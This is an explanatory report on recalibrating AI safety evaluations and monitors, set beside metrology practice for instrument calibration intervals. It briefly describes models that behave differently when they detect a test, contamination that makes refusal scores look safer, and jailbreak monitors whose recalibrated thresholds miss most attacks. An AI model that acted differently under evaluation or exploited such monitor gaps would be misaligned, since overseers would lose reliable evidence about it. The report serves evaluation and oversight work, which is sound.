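# How often AI safety evaluations need recalibration

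## What does it mean to recalibrate an AI safety evaluation?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous or tends to behave harmfully. Companies run these evaluations before they release a model, and under the European Union's AI Act they help determine which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. Most use a test suite, or benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Recalibrating an evaluation means checking it against new evidence and correcting it where it no longer fits that evidence.

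"Recalibrate" comes from the measurement of physical quantities, where laboratories recheck their instruments at intervals. So does "benchmark", which *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces to land surveyors, who cut a horizontal groove into a surface and used it as a fixed point for measuring elevations. AI safety evaluations have no reference point that stable, because the models, their users and the experts who serve as the comparison all change.

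Developers still use old results to support new decisions. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI updated two models in ChatGPT, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, which it had first released in July. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the company did not rerun its tests of AI self-improvement, because the new Sol had done about as well as the July version on several general tests and the July version had stayed below the "High" risk threshold. It ran the cybersecurity tests on near-final checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved shortly before the finished version. The gap was about a month, and OpenAI gave a reason for each shortcut. But a developer makes the same kind of inference when it uses a test passed in January to support a release in June. By then the model has changed, the test may have become easy, and the human experts' score has not been updated since it was measured.

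Other developers argue similarly. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the risk finding relies on the company's earlier assessment of a different model, Claude Fable 5, which is at least as capable overall. Google sets an "alert threshold" for each critical level of capability, and assumes that if a model stays below the threshold, no model built before the next regular test will reach the critical level. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers objected that the argument depends on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which the developer is actively building. They wanted a justified period of validity and a statement of what observed behaviour would end it.

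Some evidence supports their view. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model misbehaved less often in five families and more often in four. Several of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the best supported are the increases in the Grok and GPT families.

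### The parts that go out of date

Five parts of an evaluation can become outdated: the items, the grader, the pass threshold, the reference baseline and the model under test. The virology test that OpenAI used in August illustrates all five. The items are 350 laboratory troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, each with four to ten statements to judge. The grader is a rule that gives credit only when the model picks every true statement and no false one. The baseline comes from 36 virology experts, who averaged 22.1%, with the 78th percentile at 30.8%. OpenAI rounds this to 31% and uses it as the threshold. The model under test is the August version, at its highest reasoning setting.

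Test items become less useful as models improve or come across the answers. OpenAI picked 63 hacking challenges that an earlier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, rarely solved. The August version of Sol scored 97.06% on them.

Graders are a bigger concern when answers are open-ended, because the grader is then often another language model applying a written policy, and both the model and the policy get new versions. One example is OpenAI's "Production Benchmarks", a set of difficult conversations based on real use. In a document from August, the company described the main score as a check that the model's output broke no policy. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described the score as covering the model's response and its actions. In both documents, OpenAI warns readers against comparing scores directly with those in older cards, because policies, graders and datasets change.

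The virology threshold comes from the baseline, so if the same 36 people would do better today with better tools, 31% no longer marks the level of a strong expert. Other thresholds become outdated for different reasons. OpenAI's 30% threshold on a protein-binding test is based on a survey of 20 experts and its own specialists' judgment about what success rate would matter, so it becomes outdated when informed opinion changes.

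An evaluation result applies to a particular checkpoint with particular tools, prompts and settings, so the model's name alone doesn't identify what was tested. OpenAI runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an "upper bound", but cautions in the same document that evaluations give only a lower bound, because more prompting or further training might bring out more capability. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) advise test makers to record access dates, system prompts, scoring rubrics and the exact version of any model that acts as judge. Without that record, nobody can tell later which part of the evaluation changed.

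### Monitors and their thresholds

Test suites are mostly used before release. After release, a monitor, which is a classifier or model, checks the deployed AI system's inputs, outputs or internal states and flags some of them. It typically gives each prompt a score, and the operator has to set the threshold for flagging.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set out the usual method for monitors that look for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards). The operator collects a calibration set $C$ of harmless prompts and picks a false-positive budget $\alpha$, the share of harmless prompts that it can afford to flag. The threshold is then a quantile of the harmless scores:

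$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the monitor's score for prompt $x$, and the monitor flags any prompt that scores above $\tau_\alpha$. With 200 harmless prompts and a budget of 5%, the threshold is set so that ten of them score above it. With a budget of 1%, only two do, so a couple of unusual prompts can shift the threshold a lot.

This formula doesn't use any attacks, so it controls how often the monitor flags harmless traffic but not what share of attacks it catches. The false-alarm rate also holds only while real traffic resembles $C$. When Tehabsim and colleagues set a 5% threshold on a curated set of instructions and then applied it to prompts from real users, one detector for the Llama-2 model flagged 23.6% of the harmless ones.

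Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until somebody labels new cases, so a periodic check may find the problem only after days or weeks.

### Recalibrating, revalidating and replacing

People use "updating an evaluation" to mean three different things. Recalibrating means correcting a scale or threshold without otherwise changing the test. Revalidating means checking whether the test still measures what it should. Replacing means retiring the test, or most of its items, and switching to a new one.

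OpenAI has done all three around HealthBench, a test suite for health advice. It recalibrated the scores because longer answers tend to earn more points. The company ran several models at different lengths, estimated the effect and now subtracts it. On the HealthBench Professional version, the correction is 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. In August, Sol's answers averaged 2,894 characters, which lowered its score from 56.6 to 54.0. OpenAI also revalidated the suite by checking how well gains on each version predicted gains on other tests that it keeps separate. The Professional version was much more predictive than the original HealthBench, which OpenAI believes is nearing a noise ceiling, where differences between top models are mostly chance. OpenAI now recommends the Professional version for frontier models, though it still reports the others. It had already replaced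 an older test. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that its standard test of disallowed content had become "relatively saturated", and it introduced the Production Benchmarks to keep measuring progress.

The kind of recalibration matters. If a monitor flags too many harmless prompts, the operator can bring false alarms back to 5% by recomputing the threshold $\tau_\alpha$ on recent traffic. But this raises the threshold, which never helps the monitor catch more attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues found that, after this correction, monitors missed most attacks in some families, including some families whose attacks usually scored higher than harmless prompts. Lowering the threshold enough to catch those attacks would cause far too many false alarms.

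Cost is a reason to start with the smallest repair that might work. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) applies this principle to the maintenance of safety classifiers. Its method first updates a light layer that estimates when the classifier is wrong, and retrains the classifier itself only if that update fails to fix the problem within a fixed budget of human labels. The method also covers cases where the classifier learned a different policy in training from the one its operator wants, which rechecking against old labels would not reveal.

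"Calibration" has a second meaning in machine learning. A classifier is calibrated in this sense if its stated probabilities match outcomes. For example, of a thousand prompts that it scores at 0.9, about 900 should be harmful. A monitor can be badly calibrated in this sense and still have a well-set threshold, because the quantile rule uses only the order of the scores. Squaring every score between 0 and 1 would distort the probabilities, but it would keep the order and so leave every decision unchanged.

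Test suites can also be miscalibrated in the probability sense. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass-fail proportions, which test makers often present as probabilities of unsafe behaviour. As a rough remedy, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. One model refused 95.1% of hateful or toxic requests, which make up about 0.14% of real queries, so it would fail to refuse about 7 such requests in every 100,000 queries. The failure rate can change when the model changes, and the share of such requests can change when its users do, so the estimate also needs recalibrating in the instrument-maker's sense.

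### How an evaluation loses validity

There are seven main ways.

- Saturation: the best models score near the top, and the test suite can no longer tell them apart.
- Contamination: test items, answers or close variants get into a model's training data.
- Evaluation awareness: a model can tell a test from real use, and may behave differently in the test.
- Shifting inputs: users and attackers send prompts unlike those that the developers had when they built the test or set the monitor's threshold.
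- Shifting meanings of harm: the public, or a company's own policy, comes to count different outputs as harmful.
- A moving baseline: the experts, novices or older models that supply the comparison get better, sometimes because the people now use AI themselves.
- Better use of the same model: people find prompts, tools or extra training that get more out of a model than its testers did.

*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) includes a diagram that plots the evidence behind a decision as a curve that falls faster for some AI systems than for others. In the diagram, a new certification is due when the curve crosses a minimum. This seems like the right way to describe the problem, but setting a date for recertification requires knowing how fast the curve falls.

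Unlike the other shifts, concept shift is a change in what counts as harm, so the correct answer can change even when the model, prompts and users stay the same. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on hate speech, whose targets and coded meanings change in ways that a fixed dataset cannot capture. One of the five safety benchmark developers interviewed for the paper suggested that people's expectations of a model also change as it spreads through a community. Sometimes the shift is a policy decision. In August 2026 OpenAI added its first dedicated tests for users under 18, with stricter rules on matters such as sexual content and emotional reliance, so the same reply can now be acceptable for an adult and a failure for a teenager. Adjusting a threshold does not fix concept shift; somebody has to relabel the test items. Experts may not agree on the new labels.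 One developer told Li and colleagues that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify harm in their own field.

Little of this relabelling seems to happen. Li and colleagues designed their interview questions around concept shift, but the five benchmark developers they interviewed kept returning to leaked items and saturation as more pressing problems. One developer gives each dataset an estimated "expiration date" and updates his benchmark regularly. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. The sample is small, and the interviewers recruited it through their own networks and social media. Readers also have few tools for checking whether a benchmark is still maintained. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) provides a public database with a field for whether a benchmark is maintained, deprecated or superseded, but the field stays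 empty unless a developer fills it in.

### Drift in both directions

Stale evaluations do not always err in the same direction, so a fixed safety margin cannot cover the error.

Suppose a company sends a model 200 harmful requests and passes it if no more than 5% of the answers are unsafe. The model's true rate of unsafe answers, measured on new requests of the same kind, is 8%. But half of the 200 requests have leaked into its training data, and it has learned to refuse those specific requests. It answers about 8 of the other 100 unsafely, so it passes with a measured rate of 8 in 200, or 4%, which is half its true rate.

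Now take a better model, with a true rate of 4% and no leaked items. It also gives 8 unsafe answers, but the company has moved to a new grader that wrongly marks 6 of the 192 safe answers as unsafe. The score is 14 in 200, or 7%, and a model that meets the standard fails. More generally, if $p$ is the true unsafe rate, $c$ the leaked share of the items and $b$ the share of safe answers that the grader wrongly flags, the expected score is

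$$m = (1-c)\,p + b\,\big[1-(1-c)\,p\big]$$

With both faults, the first model's $m$ is 7%, close to the true 8%, because the two errors nearly cancel. So a steady score from one release to the next is only weak evidence that the test itself has held steady.

The direction also depends on what a high score means. Leaked items make a model look safer on a test of refusals, but more capable, and hence more dangerous, on a test of dangerous knowledge. Refusals make a model look less capable on a knowledge test, because a model that declines to answer appears not to know the answer. For one 60-question biology test, OpenAI therefore also reports the score with every refusal counted as a success, and by that measure both August models passed the 80% expert threshold.

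Evaluation errors sometimes make a model look worse than it is. When GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than its predecessor on a jailbreak test, OpenAI investigated and traced some of the errors to the grader. The cause is less clear for the August version of Sol, which did significantly worse than the previous ChatGPT model on simulated conversations about self-harm but showed no increase in undesirable responses in experiments with live users. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring after launch and look into why the results differed.

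## How do measurement laboratories decide how often to recalibrate?

Measurement laboratories set a recalibration interval by estimating how long an instrument stays within tolerance, meaning that its error is small enough for the decisions people make with it. Castrup (2005), in *Calibration Intervals from Variables Data*, dates the analysis of these intervals to the late 1950s, when technicians lengthened an instrument's interval if it passed calibration and shortened it if it failed. About a decade later, statisticians and engineers noticed that the share of instruments still within tolerance often depended on the time since their last calibration. Most of the mathematics below follows from that observation.

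### Why uncertainty grows after a calibration

In a calibration, a laboratory compares an instrument with a reference standard and records the difference. The result describes the instrument on that day. Over the following months, weights wear down or pick up dirt, and thermometers suffer shocks. According to *Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals for Laboratory Standards* (2019), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mass standards change with use even when people store and handle them with extreme care.

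Some of this change is drift, a change over time in what an instrument reads for the same true value. If drift were perfectly regular, the laboratory could subtract it. Castrup and Johnson (1994), in *Techniques for Optimizing Calibration Intervals*, describe an instrument whose error follows a straight line, $a + bt$, where $a$ is the error just after calibration, $b$ is the drift rate and $t$ is the time since calibration. But the instrument's use and surroundings vary from month to month, so the range of plausible errors around the line widens over time.

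Users rarely notice when test equipment is out of tolerance. Castrup and Johnson, writing about the US Navy, warn that such equipment seems to work properly. It may pass a faulty weapon part (a false accept) or fail a good one (a false reject).

### The recall rule

Reliability, written $R(t)$, is the probability that an instrument is still within tolerance at time $t$ after its last calibration. The laboratory chooses a reliability target, $R^*$, which is the lowest reliability it will accept at the end of an interval. It should recall the instrument at the time $T$ when

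$$R(T) = R^*$$

To find $T$, the laboratory needs a formula for $R(t)$. The simplest is the exponential model:

$$R(t) = R_0\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here $R_0$ is the reliability just after calibration and $\lambda$ is the rate at which instruments go out of tolerance. The model fits instruments for which this rate is constant, so that one calibrated ten months ago is no more likely to fail next month than one calibrated yesterday. Setting $R(T)$ equal to $R^*$ and solving gives the interval:

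$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{R_0}{R^*}$$

Suppose that 2% of the instruments still in tolerance fail each month, so $\lambda$ is about 0.02, and that the target is to have 90% in tolerance at the end of the interval. If every instrument leaves the laboratory in tolerance, the interval is 5.3 months. If calibration errors mean that only 98% do, the interval drops to 4.3 months. If the target is higher than $R_0$, the share that leave in tolerance, no interval is short enough and the laboratory has to improve its calibrations.

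Many instruments don't fail at a constant rate. The Weibull model has one more parameter, $\beta$:

$$R(t) = R_0\,e^{-(\lambda t)^{\beta}}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\ln\frac{R_0}{R^*}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The failure rate rises with time when $\beta$ is above 1, as it does for parts that wear out, and falls when $\beta$ is below 1, because the weak units fail early. When $\beta = 1$, the formula reduces to the exponential model.

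The target applies to the last day of the interval, when reliability is at its lowest. A measurement made on a randomly chosen day has better odds. With the exponential model, the average reliability over the interval is

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T R(t)\,dt = \frac{R_0 - R^*}{\ln(R_0/R^*)}$$

If every instrument starts in tolerance and the target is 85% at the end of the period, the average over the period is 92.3%. Castrup and Johnson, using figures from a Navy cost model, pair the same target with an average of 91.97%. The average and end-of-period figures are easy to confuse, and a laboratory that mistook an average of 92% for an end-of-period figure would think its instruments were much more reliable at recall than they are.

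### Estimating the failure rate

Standard reliability statistics assume that the time of each failure is known, but a calibration laboratory knows only that an instrument was, for example, in tolerance in January and out of tolerance in June. *Reliability Analysis Methods for Calibration Intervals* (Jackson and Castrup, 1987) shows how to estimate $\lambda$ from such records. The calculation needs only the time since the last calibration and whether the instrument passed. Applying it to AI tests would require at least the same data.

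Their invented example has 15 calibrations, made between one and seven months after the previous one. Thirteen instruments passed, and the average gap was 4.13 months. A quick estimate treats all 15 as if they had come back after the average gap:

$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(13/15)}{4.13} = 0.0346 \text{ per month}$$

At an 85% target, the interval is $-\ln(0.85)/0.0346$, or 4.69 months. Jackson and Castrup also used maximum likelihood, a method that picks the $\lambda$ that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. That gave about 4.6 months, close to the shortcut's result.

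They put 90% confidence limits of 3.48 and 6.34 months around the quick estimate, which are far too narrow for an estimate based on two failures. Their formula for the standard error divides by the number of calibrations, although the quantity it starts from already combines the information from all of them. Without the extra division, the limits are roughly 1.5 and 15 months, so a laboratory with fifteen records has only a rough idea of the right interval. In another of their examples, with 7,000 calibrations and 934 failures, the corrected limits are much closer together, at about 4.3 and 4.8 months.

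### Three models, three intervals

Even with plenty of data, the interval depends on the shape of the curve. Castrup and Johnson fitted three models to one set of calibration records, with a target of 85% each time:

| Model | Interval |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 102 days |
| Modified gamma | 312 days |
| Weibull | 373 days |

They judged the Weibull model right for these data. A laboratory that had assumed the exponential model would have calibrated the instrument more than three times as often as necessary, adding labour and downtime.

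A hypothetical example shows how the same data can give such different answers. Suppose that every instrument starts in tolerance and that 70% are still in tolerance after 500 days. An exponential curve through that point falls steadily from the first day and reaches 85% on day 228. A Weibull curve with $\beta = 3$ through the same point stays near 100% for months and doesn't reach 85% until day 385. Data from the first year would show which curve is right, but a laboratory doesn't collect any if it recalls every instrument at 500 days.

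The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the exponential curve in Castrup and Johnson's example had been correct, and every instrument had started in tolerance, reliability would have fallen to about 55% by the end of a 373-day interval.

Castrup and Johnson list eight models, including one for values that wander at random and one for parts that tend to fail within a narrow span of time. They recommend fitting every model to the records and choosing one based on quality of fit, together with a judgment of how well the curve represents the data and what the interval would cost.

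### Choosing the target

A laboratory has to choose how much reliability is enough, because no formula for $R(t)$ determines it. Castrup and Johnson would choose the level that minimises total cost, including the costs of calibration and of wrong decisions. The Navy's model included the cost of a failed mission and the liability for hitting the wrong target.

The damage depends heavily on how much accuracy the tester has to spare. Castrup and Johnson calculated the errors for weapon systems of which 95% were in tolerance when they arrived for testing:

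| Accuracy of the tester relative to the item | Tester's end-of-period reliability | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 95% | 0.37% | 0.46% |
| 10 to 1 | 50% | 0.70% | 1.10% |
| 2 to 1 | 95% | 1.26% | 3.57% |
| 2 to 1 | 50% | 1.77% | 12.00% |

The Navy could let half of its testers go out of tolerance by the time they are due for recalibration and still make few wrong decisions, as long as the testers are ten times as accurate as the items they test. If the testers were only twice as accurate, letting half of them go out of tolerance would lead the Navy to wrongly reject 12% of the items.

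Many organisations use a conventional reliability target instead of working out the costs. *Cost Effective Calibration Intervals Using Weibull Analysis* gives 95% as former good practice under US military standards and suggests 85% as a practical requirement for businesses, which have to take some risks. NASA derives the target from the acceptable risk of a wrong decision. Its *Metrology and Calibration* has a table of the end-of-period reliability needed to keep the probability of a false acceptance at 2%.

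NIST sets the target by how much a component contributes to a measurement's uncertainty. Components that contribute more than 25% are critical parameters, with a target of 99%. Those that contribute between 1% and 25% are secondary parameters, with a target of 95%.

Raising the target from 95% to 99% can greatly shorten the recalibration interval. With the exponential model and a perfect start, the interval becomes about five times shorter, because $-\ln(0.95)$ is about five times $-\ln(0.99)$. For an instrument that wears out along a Weibull curve with $\beta = 3$, the interval shrinks by a factor of only 1.7. A stricter target therefore adds far fewer recalibrations for instruments that fail late and predictably.

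### The first interval

A new instrument has no records, so the laboratory has to choose its first interval by judgment. The main international guidance comes from ILAC, the global association for laboratory accreditation, and OIML, an intergovernmental organisation that harmonises countries' rules on measurement. Their document ILAC-G24/OIML D 10, published in Spanish as *Directrices para la determinación de intervalos de recalibración de instrumentos de medición* (2022), recommends starting with a risk assessment. This should cover the accuracy the laboratory needs, the manufacturer's advice, how heavily the instrument will be used, its tendency to drift, its surroundings and any published data on similar devices.

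ILAC and OIML also advise laboratories to calibrate new equipment more often at first, so that any trend shows up early. They advise against fixed intervals unless a normative document, such as a reference procedure or a consensus standard, prescribes them.

NIST states on its question-and-answer page *Recommended Calibration Interval* that it generally neither requires nor recommends any set interval. Its 2019 guide does give starting intervals for laboratory standards, such as 12 months for a balance, 48 for a one-kilogram reference weight and 120 for an 18-inch steel rule. For cast-iron weights, NIST recommends six months until the laboratory has enough data to show that they are stable.

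NIST insists on a documented schedule, so a laboratory can't just write that it calibrates "as needed". NIST's example of an acceptable rule is to calibrate every year. The laboratory may postpone a calibration if control charts, historical data and comparisons with other laboratories show that the instrument is stable, but never beyond five years. For laboratories in legal metrology, which check the weights and measures used in trade, no interval may exceed ten years without an exceptional analysis of the data. NIST also lists bad reasons for changing an interval, including a lack of money and the loss of competent staff.

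### Staircase rules and the case against them

Once a laboratory has calibration results, it can revise the interval. ILAC and OIML describe five methods for doing this and let the laboratory choose, because they consider no single method best for every instrument.

The easiest method is the staircase. Under the 2022 rule, the laboratory picks a percentage of the maximum permissible error. If the instrument's deviation from the reference value is within that percentage, the next interval stays the same or gets longer; otherwise it gets shorter. The superseded English edition, ILAC and OIML's *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007), used 80% as its example but called for a shorter interval only when the deviation exceeded the full permissible error. The 2022 rule is stricter. With a permissible error of 10 grams and a limit of 80%, a scale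 that reads 9 grams off now gets a shorter interval even though it is still within tolerance.

The staircase takes little effort and adjusts intervals quickly, but the laboratory's workload is hard to plan because each instrument has its own schedule. ILAC and OIML also warn against using it to reach very long intervals, because one failure could then force the laboratory to withdraw many results.

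Statisticians have a more basic objection. In Castrup's account, by the early 1970s they had concluded that rules of this kind could not control the percentage of instruments in tolerance, and later studies supported them. A little algebra shows the problem. Suppose that a laboratory lengthens the interval by a fraction $a$ after each pass and shortens it by a fraction $b$ after each failure. In the long run the interval stops growing or shrinking only if the two effects cancel, which fixes the share of passes, $f$:

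$$f\ln(1+a) + (1-f)\ln(1-b) = 0$$

With steps of 10% up and 20% down, $f$ is about 70%. The step sizes alone determine this figure, so a laboratory that wanted 95% would still end up at 70%. To get 95% with the same 10% step up, it would have to cut the interval by about 84% after every failure. A single unlucky result would then reduce a one-year interval to two months.

Small laboratories have a reasonable answer to this. Bare, in *Simplified Calibration Interval Analysis*, argued in 2006 that recalibrating when the calculated uncertainty becomes too large is right in theory but impractical in most cases. Bare proposed a staircase with some memory, for laboratories with as few as three past calibrations per instrument:

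$$\text{new interval} = \text{old interval} \times (0.8X + 0.2Y + 0.1Z)$$

$X$ is the score for the latest calibration, and $Y$ and $Z$ are the scores for the two before it. An instrument in tolerance scores 1, and one out of tolerance scores between 0.8 and 0.3, depending on how far out it was. Three passes in a row lengthen the interval by 10%, because the weights add up to 1.1. In one of Bare's examples, an analytical balance on a six-month interval was moderately out of tolerance at its latest calibration (0.6), badly out at the one before (0.3) and in tolerance at the one before that (1). Its new interval is $6 \times 0.64$, or 3.84 months.

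Bare's weights and scores are only examples. The laboratory should change them until its instruments meet its reliability goal, and an engineer should review each new interval. The rule also needs a minimum and a maximum interval. Without a minimum, the interval for an instrument that keeps failing would shrink towards zero.

A laboratory with three records per instrument can't fit a reliability curve to them, as the corrected limits on Jackson and Castrup's example show. If it uses a staircase instead, it has to count passes and failures across all its instruments to know what reliability it is getting.

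### Control charts and drifting values

A control chart uses the actual calibration readings, which contain much more information than a pass or fail result. The laboratory plots the readings against time, calculates the drift and the scatter around it, and works out the interval directly from these. ILAC and OIML rate the method high on both reliability and effort, since the laboratory needs to know a good deal about how the instrument varies. They recommend it for objects with one fixed value, such as a gauge block or a standard resistor. The method doesn't suit instruments that don't drift.

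Castrup's 2005 paper turns this idea into a full calculation. At each calibration, the laboratory records the instrument's value before and after any adjustment. The drift over an interval is the value before adjustment minus the final value from the previous calibration. In Castrup's example, an instrument's value was 5.048 mm after calibration in July 2003 and 4.633 mm when the laboratory checked it at the end of December, a drift of −0.415 mm in 173 days. A line fitted to six such drifts has a slope of about −0.001 mm a day. Castrup also allows curves, but advises against going much beyond a cubic because the projections become unstable.

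It might seem natural to recall the instrument when the projected value reaches the tolerance limit. Castrup recommends against this, and the reason is that by then the instrument is about as likely to be outside the limit as inside it. His reliability target method adds a margin for uncertainty. For an upper limit $L_2$, the interval is the time $T$ at which

$$\hat{y}(T) + t_{\alpha,\nu}\sqrt{u_0^2 + s_{\delta|T}^2} = L_2$$

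Here $\hat{y}(T)$ is the projected value, $u_0$ is the uncertainty of the last calibration and $s_{\delta|T}$ is the uncertainty of the projected drift. The multiplier $t_{\alpha,\nu}$ comes from Student's $t$-distribution and depends on the required confidence, $1-\alpha$, and on the amount of data, $\nu$. The laboratory does the same for the lower limit and takes the shorter of the two times.

A laboratory can instead ignore the tolerance and recall the instrument when the uncertainty reaches a set limit. This suits a laboratory that has promised its customers a certain accuracy. In Castrup's example, the reliability method gave an interval of about 120 days at a confidence level of 90%, and an uncertainty limit of 0.40 mm gave about 174 days.

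Castrup notes that measured values also yield a usable interval from less data than pass-fail records do. They stay useful if the laboratory later changes its tolerance, because it can compare the old readings with the new limits. But the method assumes that the scatter around the trend is normally distributed and stays about the same over time, so it doesn't cover sudden changes, such as those caused by dropping the instrument.

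### Hours of use and quick checks

Fixed calendar intervals don't suit some instruments. The reading of a standard lamp drifts with the hours it burns, and a thermocouple, a type of temperature sensor, deteriorates with time spent at extreme temperatures. For these, ILAC and OIML suggest setting the interval in hours of use and fitting the instrument with a timer. The cost of calibration then varies with use. The method doesn't work for instruments that also drift when not in use, or for passive devices such as resistors, which need no power supply of their own. Timers also cost money, users can interfere with them, and the laboratory can't predict when an instrument will be due for calibration.

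Another option is to check the instrument often and calibrate it fully only when a check fails. ILAC and OIML call this in-service checking, or "black-box" testing, after the purpose-built device that can do the checks. At least once a day, the user tests a few critical parameters and sends the instrument for full calibration if any is outside its limits. This method suits sound level meters and radiation dosimeters with a built-in source. It also suits instruments far from the laboratory, because they stay in service until a check fails.

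The instrument may have errors that the black box doesn't measure. Someone has to decide in advance which parameters are critical, and a wrong choice can go unnoticed for a long time. The black box may also drift, so it needs its own recalibration interval.

### Groups of instruments

A laboratory with hundreds of identical instruments can pool their records, which solves the other methods' shortage of data. The usual American guide is the National Conference of Standards Laboratories' *Establishment & Adjustment of Calibration Intervals* (2010), known as RP-1. *Recalibration Intervals for Radiation Detection Instruments* (Pibida, Estes and colleagues, 2021) applies RP-1's analysis to two models of radiation survey meter and an electronic dosimeter. It also explains how to use control charts to follow single instruments, since one unit may behave differently from its group.

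In the method Castrup and Johnson describe, the laboratory groups instruments by manufacturer and model, sorts their calibrations by the time since the previous one, and calculates the percentage in tolerance for each span of time. It then fits the reliability models to these percentages and solves for the recalibration interval.

The calculated interval is only as reliable as the records behind it. Castrup and Johnson require a history without gaps and the same tolerances and procedures throughout. They also want each instrument's condition recorded on arrival, before anyone adjusts it. If a technician adjusts an out-of-tolerance instrument first and then writes "in tolerance", the failure goes unrecorded and the calculated interval comes out too long.

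ILAC and OIML compare the five methods in a table of ratings:

| Method | Reliability | Effort | Balance of workload | Suits particular devices | Availability of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Control chart | High | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Hours of use | Medium | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| In-service checks | High | Low | Medium | High | High |
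| Group statistics | Medium | High | Low | Low | Medium |

In-service checks get the best ratings overall. Group statistics are rated only medium for reliability, which is surprising given how strongly the statisticians prefer them. ILAC and OIML note, though, that good software improves that rating. These ratings are broad judgments not backed by figures, and a laboratory with long, clean records may well find that they don't match its experience.

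### Instruments with many parameters

A modern instrument often measures several quantities over several ranges. Laboratories usually declare the whole instrument out of tolerance if any one parameter fails. If an instrument has ten independent parameters, each 98% likely to be in tolerance, the chance that all ten are in tolerance is $0.98^{10}$, or 82%. To raise that to 95%, each parameter would need to be about 99.5% likely to be in tolerance.

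Castrup argues that this practice wastes money and hides risk. One or two unstable parameters can shorten the interval for the whole instrument, so technicians recalibrate the many stable ones unnecessarily. The unstable parameter may even be one that nobody uses. If technicians record only that the instrument failed, the record doesn't show why.

The remedy is stratified calibration, in which the laboratory keeps records and calculates an interval for each parameter separately, then sets every interval to a multiple of the shortest. Suppose one parameter of a ten-parameter instrument needs calibration every 6 months, three need it every 12 months and the other six every 24. Over two years, the laboratory recalls the instrument four times and does 16 parameter calibrations ($4 + 3 \times 2 + 6$). Calibrating every parameter at each recall would take 40.

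### Reviewing past results

When an instrument fails calibration, the laboratory has to deal with the measurements already made with it. According to ILAC and OIML, one purpose of calibration is to confirm whether the equipment has changed in a way that casts doubt on results since the last check. Some organisations have a set procedure for dealing with those results. NASA's Ames research centre, for example, has a form called an "Out-of-Tolerance Investigation Report".

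When an instrument was in tolerance at its last calibration but is out of tolerance at this one, the laboratory doesn't know when it went wrong, so every result in between is suspect. If the failure was equally likely on any day, about half of those results are sound on average, but the laboratory can't tell which ones. A laboratory that issues 40 results a week and calibrates once a year would have about 2,080 to review. If it also ran a quick weekly check that could detect the fault, only the last 40 or so would be in doubt.

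Measured values also help a laboratory decide which work to repeat after an instrument fails calibration. If the instrument has drifted steadily, the laboratory can estimate when it crossed the limit and how large the error was on any given date, then compare that error with the margin in each decision. A part that passed by a wide margin would have passed anyway, but a borderline part needs a new test. If the laboratory recorded only that the instrument failed, it may have to repeat all of the work.

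The cost of such a review gives laboratories a reason to recalibrate more often than they would if they considered only the price of calibration. The longer an instrument goes unchecked, the more results depend on it, and some decisions based on those results may be impossible to reverse.

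## How quickly do test suites become too easy?

Some test suites become too easy for the best AI models within months, while others still distinguish between them after five years. Nobody has kept records of each suite's condition from repeated checks, so the evidence consists of one survey of 60 suites at a single point in time and a few closely followed cases.

### Measuring saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned saturation into a number. They take the top five models on a suite and compare the gap between the best score, $s_1$, and the fifth, $s_5$, with the gap that chance could produce. For a suite of $n$ questions, they estimate the standard error of the gap, $SE$, and from it the saturation index, $S$:

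$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right]$$

The index is 1 when all five models have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues classify values of at least 0.7 as high and values of at least 0.9 as very high.

MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems. The best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best scored 98.2%. With 500 problems, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points, so the one-point gap is only 0.30 standard errors and the index is 0.92.

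Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of $n$, where the usual standard error divides by $n$, because their suites range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand and the largest would otherwise dominate the results. With the usual formula, the standard error for MATH-500 shrinks to 0.7 points and its index drops to 0.14, which counts as low. In the paper's sensitivity check, the two formulas ranked the suites in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of suites stayed in the same band out of five. The index is therefore good for judging which of two suites is more saturated, but poor for counting how many suites are saturated.

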